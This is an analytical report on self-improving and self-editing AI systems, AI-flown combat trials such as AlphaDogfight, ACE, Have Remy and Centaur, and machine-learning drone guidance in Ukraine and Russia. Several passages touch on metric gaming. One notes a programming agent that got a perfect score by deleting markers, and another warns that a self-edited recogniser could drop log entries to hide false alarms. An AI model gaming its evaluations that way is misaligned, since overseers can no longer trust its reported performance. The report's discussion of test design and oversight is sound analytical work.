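In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that examines past results and tells the agent what to work on. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this step editable as well so that the method could work outside programming. An agent that becomes better at programming probably also becomes better at rewriting its own code, but becoming better at recognising tanks, for example, does not make it a better programmer.

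The new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot test, about as much as its predecessor, although nobody had tailored it to programming. It also learned to predict whether a scientific conference would accept a paper, reaching 71% on the test set, compared with 63% for a published system that people had designed. The starting score of zero on this second task is misleading, because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format.

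Some of the edits, such as adding a lasting memory and a way for the system to track its performance, improved the search for further edits. The team then applied the edited improvement procedures to a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. The original procedure typically produced no improvement in 50 rounds, while the transferred ones produced substantially better graders.

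People still supplied the tasks, the frozen language models and the evaluation, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing parents. The team says the results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

The method for choosing which agent to modify next may also need improvement. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* found that an agent's programming score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Its method therefore judges an agent by the combined scores of its descendants, and it beat earlier self-improving programming agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot in less time. For anyone overseeing such a process, this means that a version with an unimpressive score may lead to the largest later changes.

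### A model that writes its own training material

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, let a model change its own weights using a method called SEAL. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes a list of the passage's implications, and trains on them. In the outer loop, the researchers ask the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the text again. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the kind of material that led to better answers.

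A model with seven billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training, and training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%. Accuracy rose to 39.7% when the training also included implications that the model wrote without the outer loop. With the outer loop, it reached 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% achieved with material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

In another experiment, a small model working on visual puzzles chose how to transform the few available examples and which training settings to use. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. A configuration designed by people got 100%, but the researchers had picked puzzles that could be solved with it.

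*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, but that SEAL and the paper's own experiments let the model produce only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. SEAL also needed questions with known answers for every passage.

The weaknesses would be serious in a weapon. As the model learned new passages, its performance on earlier ones gradually declined, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A recogniser that updated itself to handle new camouflage could get worse at telling an ambulance from an armoured carrier, so testers would have to repeat the old tests after each update as well as check the new skill. Testing a single self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, because it meant training and evaluating a whole model. US Army and Air Force research programmes paid for part of the work, though the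 experiments did not involve weapons.

### AI that helps to build its successor

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for better programs. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the better versions go into the instructions for the next proposals. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, it normally works on problems its users supply rather than on its own code.

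Sometimes, however, the problem a system is given is part of building the next model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system sped up an important calculation in training Gemini, the model family it runs on, by 23%. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Halving the time would take about 69 successive savings of that size, so the gain is useful but far from a runaway process. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

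A year later, the work had become routine. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers regularly use the system to design the company's next AI chips, and in two days it found better rules for managing a computer's fast temporary memory, a job that had taken people months. Yang, at Stanford, similarly had AI search possible training algorithms, covering more than researchers could by hand.

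People still do a lot in this arrangement. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically provides the evaluator, a description of the problem and a simple program to start from. Preparing these can be the hard part. The search itself may run overnight, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who first worked for many months to discover which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

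AlphaEvolve produced a new design for an arithmetic circuit with unnecessary parts removed, and the design had to pass checks that it still did the same calculation. These checks were possible because engineers can specify exactly what such a circuit should do, but no comparable specification exists for recognising military vehicles.

### Reward functions for robots

The closest laboratory parallel to AI designing a weapon's controller comes from robotics, where the reward formula for a physical skill is hard to write. A robot rewarded only for forward speed, for example, may learn to throw itself forward and fall over.

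In *Eureka* (2023), a language model writes the reward formula as code, then revises it using the results of training a robot with it in simulation. These rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one set of simulated robot tasks and on 15 of 20 dexterity tasks in another. Most correlated only weakly with the human-written rewards, even when they worked better.

*DrEureka* (2024) applied the method to real robots. A language model also chose how much the simulator should vary its physical conditions, a technique called domain randomisation. If friction changes between attempts, for example, the robot can't come to depend on one exact value, which helps it cope with the simulation-to-reality gap. On real terrain, a four-legged robot trained this way went 34% faster and 20% farther than one trained with human-designed rewards and settings. Another could balance on a yoga ball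 for minutes at a time, indoors and outdoors.

Hyperagents went further in 2026 by improving the agent that writes the rewards. The agent practised writing rewards for walking forward, then had to write one for a task it had not seen, which was to make a simulated four-legged robot raise its body as high as possible. The median score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.348 for a reward that directly measured height. The new rewards nearly always made the robot jump, whereas those from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customised for the task often left it standing tall. The difference in scores between these two systems was not statistically significant over five runs.

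A developer could use the same steps for an interceptor drone. A language model would write a reward for closing on a target without crashing, and engineers would train the controller in a simulator and then freeze it. The drone would be like any other weapon trained in simulation, except that no person wrote the reward. Engineers could still read the reward formula, which is easier than reading millions of weights. But if good formulas often look unlike those an expert would write, engineers can't reliably predict the drone's behaviour from the formula and will have to watch the trained drone.

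None of the systems described so far was a weapon. They did their trial and error on servers, where tests are cheap, quick and automatic and a failed version does no damage. DrEureka ended with a test on a real robot, but the task was to stay on top of a ball, and anyone can see when a robot falls off. Failure can be harder to detect in a weapon, because a drone strike on the wrong vehicle may look successful until someone inspects the wreck.

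### When a better score means more false engagements

The toy recogniser described earlier gives a tractor a total of 0.55 and reports an armoured vehicle when the total exceeds 0.6. In this invented example, a developer lets an automated process edit the recogniser's code and keeps the version with the highest hit rate, which is the share of armoured vehicles that it reports. The test set contains 100 armoured vehicles and 900 other objects, including 150 tractors. The process tries lowering the threshold to 0.5.

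| Measure | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles reported, out of 100 | 80 | 95 |
| Other objects reported, out of 900 | 9 | 90 |
| Hit rate (the score) | 80% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 10% |
| Share of reports that are correct | 90% | 51% |

The score rises by 15 points, so the process keeps the edit. But a weapon that attacked everything the recogniser reported would now make ten times as many false engagements in the test. The score does not penalise lowering the threshold further, because doing so can never reduce the hit rate, and a recogniser that reported every object as an armoured vehicle would score 100%.

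The false-alarm rate, the share of non-targets that the recogniser reports as targets, would reveal the problem. The developer could accept only edits that raise the hit rate and keep the false-alarm rate at or below 1%, though a person would have to decide that 1% is tolerable.

That decision depends on where the weapon will fly. In an area with 10 armoured vehicles and 990 other objects, the edited recogniser would correctly report about 9 or 10 of the vehicles but also report about 99 other objects as vehicles, so fewer than one report in ten would be correct. Even the original would make more false reports (about 10) than correct ones (about 8). A recogniser that was right 90% of the time in the test can therefore be unacceptable in a busy farming district, even if its code hasn't changed.

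An overall rate can also hide a much higher rate for one kind of object. If all 90 false alarms were tractors, the recogniser would be raising a false alarm for 60% of the tractors in the test set, and a farmer would be in far more danger than a reader would expect from the overall rate of 10%. The developer would need a separate rate for each kind of object, measured on images that were not used to choose the winning version.

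The developer should also keep the test images and the program that counts the errors on a separate system that the process cannot edit. If the recogniser's own code writes the log the developer uses to count false alarms, an edit that drops some entries will improve the count, just as deleting the markers gave the programming agent a perfect score.

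## Simulated combat and flight tests

The public tests that come closest to an autonomous weapon are in air combat. In under three years, engineers went from testing self-taught software in a simulator to having it fly a real fighter jet.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) chose eight teams to train agents for dogfighting, or close-range combat between aircraft. The teams ranged from small companies to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and each agent flew a simulated F-16 fighter. DeMay, White and colleagues, who helped run the contest at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022).

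The laboratory supplied practice opponents of increasing skill. One, called Zombie, flew straight and level. A scripted opponent recognised the state of the fight and chose a prepared response, such as slowing sharply so that a pursuer would overshoot. The most skilled, AlphaMav0, learned by self-play against its own earlier versions. Each new version joined the pool of opponents once it won often enough, so AlphaMav0 faced more variety than if it had fought only its latest copy.

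At the first event, in November 2019, the competitors' agents struggled just to fly the aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. By August 2020 an agent called Falco, from the small company Heron Systems, had beaten Lockheed Martin's agent in the final by 16 kills to 4. It then fought a human pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Banger flew the simulated jet in a virtual-reality headset and lost all five fights. Most ended around the time the two aircraft first passed each other. Banger survived the early passes and prolonged the fight only in the fifth.

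Reports differ on how much Falco had practised. *AI Versus Ace* gives 4 billion dogfights, equivalent to about 12 years of combat experience, but then each dogfight would have lasted only about a tenth of a second. Aviation Week's figure of at least 4 billion training examples makes more sense, if each example is a fraction of a second of flight.

### What the simulator gave away

Lockheed Martin's team reports in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) that each agent received the opponent's exact position, velocity, orientation and remaining health, with no sensor noise. A real pilot has to find the opponent by eye or radar, may lose sight of it, and can only guess how badly it is damaged. DeMay and colleagues call this perfect information unrealistic. They tried to give Banger the same information through the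 headset, but Banger had to read it from a display, while Falco received it as numbers.

The simulated gun was generous too. It fired no bullets. Instead, an aircraft lost health whenever it was inside a cone 2° wide that extended from 500 to 3,000 feet in front of its opponent's nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

(3000 − d) / 2500,

which is 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. The cone is only about 105 feet across at its far end, so winning depended on pointing the nose very precisely. This suits software that knows exactly where the target is and can correct its aim 50 times a second. There were no missiles, so neither side had to fight at long range or avoid a shot from an opponent it couldn't see.

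Falco won mostly with aggressive head-on gun attacks. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that developers had not yet trained the simulated agents to follow combat training rules or the limits that keep a pilot from damaging the jet. Banger used tactics like those for a real F-16. A person could also take greater risks in a simulator, but five fights gave Banger little time to change habits formed over a career.

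DeMay and colleagues do not report a rematch with noisy data or a realistic gun, so it is unknown how much each advantage contributed to the 5–0 score. The result was not limited to one company's method, though, since Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course 5–0. That agent had three separately trained flying policies and a fourth that chose which of them to use at each moment.

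Training that agent required a lot of human help. The simulator rewarded only damage to the opponent, and an untrained agent might never point the aircraft's nose accurately enough to cause any. Pope and colleagues therefore added rewards based on expert knowledge, a practice called reward shaping. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping can encourage unintended behaviour and stop an agent from finding the best tactics. They preferred to train their own agents with a curriculum that started with an easier task and gradually approached the full fight.

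Chinese researchers were publishing similar work at about the same time. Among the studies Pope and colleagues review, Qiming Yang and colleagues trained an agent in their own simulator to choose from a fixed list of manoeuvres. Zhixiao Sun and colleagues trained several agents together, letting each choose a basic manoeuvre, such as a climb or a turn, and then adjust how to fly it. Pope and colleagues object that most earlier studies, including Yang's, used either such lists or crude simulators. An agent that selects "turn left" leaves much of the flying to other code, so its success is weak evidence that it could control a real jet. These studies show that Chinese groups were working openly on the method, but they are poor evidence of what China's air force can do.

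### From the simulator to an F-16

AlphaDogfight was a preliminary to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which put machine-learning agents into the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 that can imitate how other aircraft handle. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) dates the first flights to December 2022. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), ACE's agents dogfought computer-generated aircraft in these flights, while agents from AFRL's own programme practised long-range engagements against a simulated adversary.

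In September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks. The agents began defensively and then moved on to attacking. The jets reached 1,200 miles per hour and came within 2,000 feet of each other, sometimes nose to nose. Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between agents, and Defense News reports that they never had to take over. The Air Force and DARPA said they aimed to show that they could test such software safely, and what they disclosed supports only that. They declined to say how often the agents won, and the published record contains no score to support the common description of the flights as AI beating a pilot.

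Between December 2022 and September 2023, the X-62A made 21 flights, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Engineers sometimes uploaded new software while the jet was in the air. A good flight in December was therefore little evidence of how well the September version would fly, although it did show that the team had a working procedure for making changes.

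The agents also had an easier task than a combat pilot. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by a test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, notes that the X-62A tests did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. The opponent was trying to win a practice fight but was not hiding, jamming the X-62A's radar or sending out false signals.

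Combat demonstrations continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*, and other researchers used the X-62A to test a way of keeping an aircraft within safe limits whoever or whatever is flying it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software based on control barrier functions, which intervenes when a command would take the aircraft past a limit. In a simplified version, engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit, and allow only commands for which

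dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α sets how quickly the aircraft may approach the limit. Suppose that h is the height above a minimum altitude and α is 0.1 per second. At 1,000 feet above the minimum, the jet may descend at up to 100 feet per second, but at 100 feet above it, only at 10. The software passed all 14 of its planned tests in September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human was flying, so these tests did not show how a learned agent would behave when the software kept overruling it.

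### Missile evasion and the flights of 2026

Throughout 2025, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project to train agents to evade missiles. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin produced dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with randomised conditions. The best agents then moved on to more detailed simulators. In the last of these, the students sat in the cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in the air. The project made about half a dozen live flights, using at least five of the agents.

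The crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and started the test. The agent then flew the aircraft against a simulated missile. The crew took back control once the agent had evaded the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. Most manoeuvres looked familiar, but in one case an agent that needed to turn left banked right and pushed the nose down, lifting the crew out of their seats. This may have been a good way to evade the missile, but a pilot watching it would have had trouble telling a clever move from a fault, which matters if the pilot is there to intervene.

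The participants tested whether behaviour learned in simple simulators would carry over to a jet, and they judged that it did. They did not publish a rate of successful evasion, and some scenarios were impossible to survive.

Flight testing then spread beyond the X-62A, of which only one exists. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit called VENOM. A cockpit switch gives control to the agent or takes it back. DARPA plans to use several such aircraft to test agents for long-range combat between groups of jets. James Valpiani, who managed that programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about whether combat AI will perform reliably in the confusion of modern war. The announcement mentions no opponent or combat result.

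### Centaur and Saab's own agents

The German company Helsing trained an agent called Centaur for combat beyond visual range, in which aircraft fight with radar and missiles at distances too great for the pilots to see each other. Helsing (2025) says Centaur learned by self-play and could gain decades of simulated experience in 24 hours. It flew on a Swedish Gripen E fighter on 28 May and 3 June 2025, less than six months after the project began. A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

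Accounts of the first two flights differ slightly. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) says they took place "via a simulator", while Helsing says the aircraft gave control to Centaur on both dates. Perhaps a real aircraft flew against simulated opponents. In the third flight, Centaur faced a real Gripen D with a human crew, which Breaking Defense reports it tracked using sensor data. This was harder than working from the perfect information provided in AlphaDogfight.

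TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that a radar surveillance aircraft sent targeting data to both Centaur and its opponent. In some runs, the team cut off Centaur's command data to see whether the agent could cope. Centaur manoeuvred the jet and cued the pilot when to fire simulated missiles. Neither company published a win rate, though Helsing described the agent as having "human-level capabilities" and a Saab test pilot predicted that few human pilots would be able to beat such agents for long.

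Saab, which makes the Gripen, then revealed its own agents in November 2026. They learn through millions of hours of simulated flight in what Saab calls the AI Fighter Pilot Academy. Kolibowski reports in *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E* (2026) that one of them controlled a Gripen E in long-range combat scenarios. Felstead puts the first flights in 2025, but according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026), the company has been flight-testing its agents for around two years. Neither account gives a result against an opponent.

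Saab says the agents are ready for operational deployment and that the Swedish air force could absorb them within "months, or single digits of years". One reason for this confidence is that the Gripen E keeps mission software separate from the functions that keep it flying, so an error in a new agent is less likely to crash the jet. But this separation would not protect someone the agent wrongly recommended as a target.

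The other reason is computing power. Saab says its new computer can run a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time it once took to run it 1,200 times. If that time is one hour, each of the computer's 1,152 graphics processors would have to simulate about 870,000 hours of flight per hour. That rate is more plausible for a simple model of two aircraft than for a detailed model of radar, jamming and weather.

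### Crossing the simulation-to-reality gap

*VisFly* (2024), which presents a simulator for small drones, describes how engineers can narrow this gap by making the simulator more realistic or by varying it through domain randomisation, which helped the yoga-ball robot. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Maneuver Control of a Variable-Pitch MAV* (2025) randomises sensor noise and the estimated properties of the aircraft, starting with small variations so that the network can learn basic control before conditions become difficult.

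The best-known success is in drone racing. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2023) describes Swift, a small quadcopter that Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel trained to fly through a course of gates using its onboard camera and computer. They first trained it in simulation, then flew it on the real course and recorded how its motion and its estimates of its own position differed from the simulation. They added models of those differences to the simulator and trained Swift again. It won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time.

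Swift reacted faster than its opponents and had motion-sensor data that they lacked, although their cameras supplied more frames per second. It also knew the layout of the course. Human pilots can often recover from a crash, but Swift could not, and a change in lighting could disrupt its vision. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a tournament in Abu Dhabi, away from its makers' laboratory, and beat three former Drone Racing League champions. It had a single forward-facing camera, and its neural network sent commands directly to the motors. Both drones flew through fixed gates, and neither had to pursue an evading target.

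A moving target makes the problem harder. In an October 2026 project, *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko built a small aeroplane to intercept drones like the Shahed, which flies long distances and explodes on its target. The prototype used off-the-shelf parts and one camera. An operational version would carry explosives and destroy itself.

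The engineers first fitted the aircraft with a vane that measured the angle of the airflow, flew it three times, and used the recorded flight data to estimate how the aircraft responds to its controls. They then put these estimates into the simulator.

Then they made the simulated camera unreliable. The detection software draws a box around the target in each frame, and in simulation the probability of a detection at a distance of d metres was

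0.05 + 0.95 × e^(−d/150).

This gives about 73% at 50 metres, 40% at 150 metres and 18% at 300 metres. Missed detections came in clusters, as they do with real cameras. The boxes were also noisy, late, and sometimes wrong in the same direction for about a second at a time. A controller trained on perfect boxes might have learned to follow every box exactly, and then swerved at the first bad frame.

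A network turned the filtered camera data and the aircraft's own measurements into throttle and rudder commands, among others, 50 times a second. Its reward had several parts. It gained points for getting closer, for keeping the target near the centre of the image and for intercepting it early, and lost points for violent movements and for flying close to a stall. The reward for getting closer levelled off at high speed. If the chosen safe closing speed were 20 metres per second (an invented figure), closing at that speed would earn 0.76 for each step and closing twice as fast only 0.96. This discouraged reckless dives. The bonus for an early interception also removed any reason to circle near the target collecting points.

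In simulation, the learned controller beat two standard guidance methods under most conditions. It also intercepted manoeuvring drones in real flights, which shows that it can work on a real aircraft. The comparison with standard methods took place only in simulation, so the flights do not show whether it works better than they do. The simulated targets followed paths that the engineers specified and did not learn from the interceptor's behaviour, unlike the attackers in Go, which learned from KataGo's.

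### Was the software still learning in flight?

None of these developers reports a model changing its own weights during a flight. The evidence that this did not happen is strongest for AlphaDogfight, because *AI Versus Ace* says the rules did not allow the models to learn while they competed. The evidence from the other tests is mostly indirect. Crews selected finished agents from a tablet or menu, and engineers made the changes to them.

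Engineers on the ground replaced the X-62A's software with a new version while it was in flight. This was not in-use learning, because people made the change and decided when to make it. As with in-use learning, though, the aircraft may land with different software from the version it took off with. A test crew knows about the change, but a commander who had approved the earlier version might not.

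One of the models flown in the ACE programme was a liquid time-constant network, whose speed of response depends on its input. Despite the word "liquid" in its name, its weights stay fixed after training, though it has a kind of memory.

| System | Opponent | Published result | Main artificial advantages | Which of the five cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falco, AlphaDogfight (2020) | F-16 pilot in a simulator | Won 5–0 | Perfect information, a gun that needed only aim | 2 |
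| ACE agents on the X-62A (2023) | Crewed F-16 | Withheld | Cooperative opponent, no real-world sensors | 2 (probable), with frequent new versions |
| Have Remy agents (2025) | Simulated missiles | No evasion rate | Missile existed only in software | 2 |
| Centaur on the Gripen E (2025) | Crewed Gripen D | No win rate | Data from a radar aircraft, simulated weapons | 2 (probable) |
| Saab's agents on the Gripen E (disclosed 2026) | Not disclosed | None | Not disclosed | 2 (probable), perhaps moving towards 3 |
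| Swift (2023) | Three champion drone racers | Won 15 of 25 races | Known course, fast reactions | 2, after corrections from flight data |
| Fixed-wing interceptor (2026) | Manoeuvring drones | Successful interceptions | Opponent did not adapt | 2 for the controller; the detector's training is undisclosed |

Saab's agents may move from the second case to the third. Felstead quotes Peter Nilsson, who leads the work, describing the academy's purpose as a capability that can "learn, improve and be relevant over time". Nilsson wants to shorten the time between learning from experience and putting the result into service. If that experience includes operational flights, people will be retraining the agents between missions, as in the third case. Nilsson also says Saab will gather evidence before each aircraft test.

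### Choosing a target that someone else has already chosen

The trials are good evidence that self-taught software can manoeuvre well. It outflew a skilled pilot under rules that favoured it, flew a real jet safely near another, and guided a cheap drone to a moving target. There is less public evidence about tactics, because scores from the most realistic tests were not published. No published trial tested whether the software could distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones.

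In AlphaDogfight, the only other aircraft was always the enemy. Centaur had to track its opponent with sensors, but everyone involved knew that the opponent was the Gripen D. The Have Remy agents had nothing to attack. None of the tests included an airliner passing through the area or a friendly jet with a broken identification transmitter. Safety was a good reason to leave such aircraft out of the live flights, but not out of the simulations.

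The interceptor's controller requires little information about its target. The detection software gives a confidence score from 0 to 1 that the box contains a drone, but the score does not indicate whose drone it is. The interceptor and the target in the tests used the same model of airframe, so the outline alone could not have distinguished friend from enemy. The reward function has no term for identity either, so the controller earns reward for reaching whatever is in the box.

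The size of the box is not enough to identify the target, because the engineers estimate distance by assuming the target's width. With their camera, an object 2 metres wide that spans 20 pixels is about 110 metres away, but an airliner with a 36-metre wingspan would span the same 20 pixels at about 2 kilometres. A detector might distinguish them by shape, and in an air-defence system a ground radar would normally direct the interceptor towards a particular target first. Whoever runs the radar then decides what to attack. That may be reasonable, but it means that a successful interception is evidence about the interceptor's steering rather than its ability to choose a target.

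Engineers can use barrier functions to keep an aircraft above a minimum altitude or inside a boundary, however strangely the learned agent behaves, because the aircraft can measure its height and position. They have no comparable measurement of whether a target is civilian, so they can't write a similar rule against attacking civilians. A boundary could keep the weapon out of a town, for example, but not stop it from attacking an ambulance on a road outside it.

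Saab's agents may come closer to this kind of judgement, since AIN lists area denial and battle damage assessment among the tasks they have practised. An agent assessing damage might mistake rescuers around a burning vehicle for a crew that is still fighting, and its assessment could influence whether a pilot strikes again. Saab has not published error rates for damage assessment.

For now, Centaur recommends a shot and the pilot decides whether to take it, so the pilot is supposed to catch such mistakes. To test how well this works, a trial would have to include wrong recommendations, some of them to fire on civilian or friendly aircraft, and record how many the pilot rejects and how many seconds the pilot has to reject them. The published accounts of the Gripen flights report that Centaur's recommendations reached the pilot, but not whether the pilot ever had reason to reject one.

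## Records of weapons in use

Ukraine and Russia have put machine-learning software into far more weapons than any test programme has, and they use it against people who jam, hide and shoot back. But most of what outsiders know about its use comes from companies trying to sell their products and ministries seeking partners.

### Terminal guidance on small drones

The most common of these weapons is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a small quadcopter. A pilot steers it into a target while watching its camera feed, but jamming often cuts the radio link before impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. A module on the drone then finds the same object in each new camera frame and steers towards it without the pilot's signal.

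*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes modules, each smaller than a bar of soap, that raise the share of drones reaching their target from around 10–20% to 70–80%. At the lower rates, a unit needs 5 to 10 drones on average for one to reach its target, compared with about 1.3 at the higher rates. This roughly matches the study's estimate that one or two drones can now do a job that used to take eight or nine.

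These numbers are plausible, but the study drew on interviews with officials and manufacturers, not a controlled comparison. Pilots may choose easier targets for the guided drones. To count as successful, a drone also only has to land within a "reasonable radius", not hit a particular point.

AI-guided drones were still rare in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built. Researcher Kateryna Bondar told Breaking Defense that she estimated the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. In June 2026, the government still described putting AI guidance on every front-line drone as a goal.

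A drone with terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon if the pilot has chosen the target. Bondar said in GZERO's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet in use in Ukraine. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a National Guard drone programmer described the existing technology as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance.

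The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes the two most common uses of the ministry's models. One is terminal guidance. In the other, a drone enters a designated area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The drone is an autonomous weapon if that logic allows it to attack without a person's approval, which the ministry does not make clear.

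The ministry reports, in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, that new interceptors autonomously destroy Shahed-type drones, and that one developer's technology can automate 95% of the interception process. The remaining 5% may or may not include the decision to attack. Kryzhanivska reports that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. These designs run on small computers that cost about $100.

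### What the recognisers learn from

Public accounts of these systems mostly describe software that learned from images people had collected. The Ukrainian ministry's Avengers team began in 2022 with footage from fixed cameras beside main roads, which it labelled and used to train models to recognise Russian vehicles. The models became much less useful after Russian forces left northern Ukraine and stopped driving freely along the roads. Drone footage showed the same kinds of vehicle from new angles and at different sizes and resolutions. The team built a new dataset in response to this distribution shift.

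Volunteers and private companies helped label the images, following written standards that covered details such as image resolution and season. The team kept a separate set of images for testing, including some of tanks in bushes and under anti-drone nets. It found that small models, each trained for a particular kind of footage, were more accurate than one large model. Small models are also quick to retrain and suit the cheap chips on expendable drones.

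By August 2026 the ministry's training platform, Avengers Labs, held 5 million labelled frames, equivalent to about 46 hours of continuous video at 30 frames a second. *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that another dataset, for NATO and Ukrainian users, gained more than 500,000 hours of drone footage. The comparison is rough, because the labelled frames presumably come from many separate moments, but it suggests that varied, well-labelled images are much scarcer than footage.

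The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says a system trained on the Avengers data detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, across more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate. It is also unclear how anyone counted the targets that neither the software nor a person noticed. The system analyses video for people who use DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield-management software, so the figure does not measure how well a weapon picks targets on its own.

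### Opening the archive

Ukraine gave more developers access to this material in 2026. Early in the year it opened Brave1 Dataroom, which is built on software from the US company Palantir. According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, the platform started with ordinary and thermal images that soldiers had collected of aerial targets, including Shaheds. More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by June.

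In March Ukraine's government offered battlefield data to its allies. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) quotes then defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov describing millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights. Ukraine announced a data partnership with Germany in April. In August Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Avengers Labs, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British companies can use Avengers Labs.

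An official explains in United24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that companies submit their training code to the platform, which trains the model there on the footage, and that they cannot copy the footage.

Not all of this work goes into weapons. The first product of the British agreement should help protect a defence site from protesters and spies. However, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Britain was also considering using the data to identify targets.

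Russia followed in October. Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) reports that the defence ministry has a platform that gives drone developers access to combat data, and that more than 40 organisations have joined. Sputnik is Russian state media, but the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi also reported the service, in *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*. Analysts in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* say Russia's reliance on Western servers had limited how much drone footage it could save, so it may have less to share.

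### From new footage to new software

When the enemy changes something, such as the netting on its tanks, an update requires soldiers to record the new appearance, people to label it, developers to retrain and test the model, and someone to load the new version onto drones. This is learning between missions, the third of the five cases, and people control each stage.

The clearest public information on how long it takes to adapt a model to new threats comes from Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. CSIS reports that when a new type appears, the team needs about a week just to collect enough recordings, before it retrains the model and updates all the stations remotely. Updating an attack drone could take longer, because it may be in a crate near the front, while Zvook's stations stay in place and switched on. There is no comparable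 public figure for the whole process in an attack drone.

Attackers also have to find out what their drones hit. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, argues that Russia learns this from videos that civilians post. He counts roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv over 48 hours in the recent daylight raids. Analysts suspect Russia of using these raids to calibrate its guidance systems. A recovered drone whose software had changed in response to an earlier raid would support that suspicion.

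### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous report of an autonomous weapon attacking people concerns an earlier war, in Libya. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, reported that in 2020 forces allied with the Libyan government and backed by Turkey drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It said that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. The Panel added that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition.

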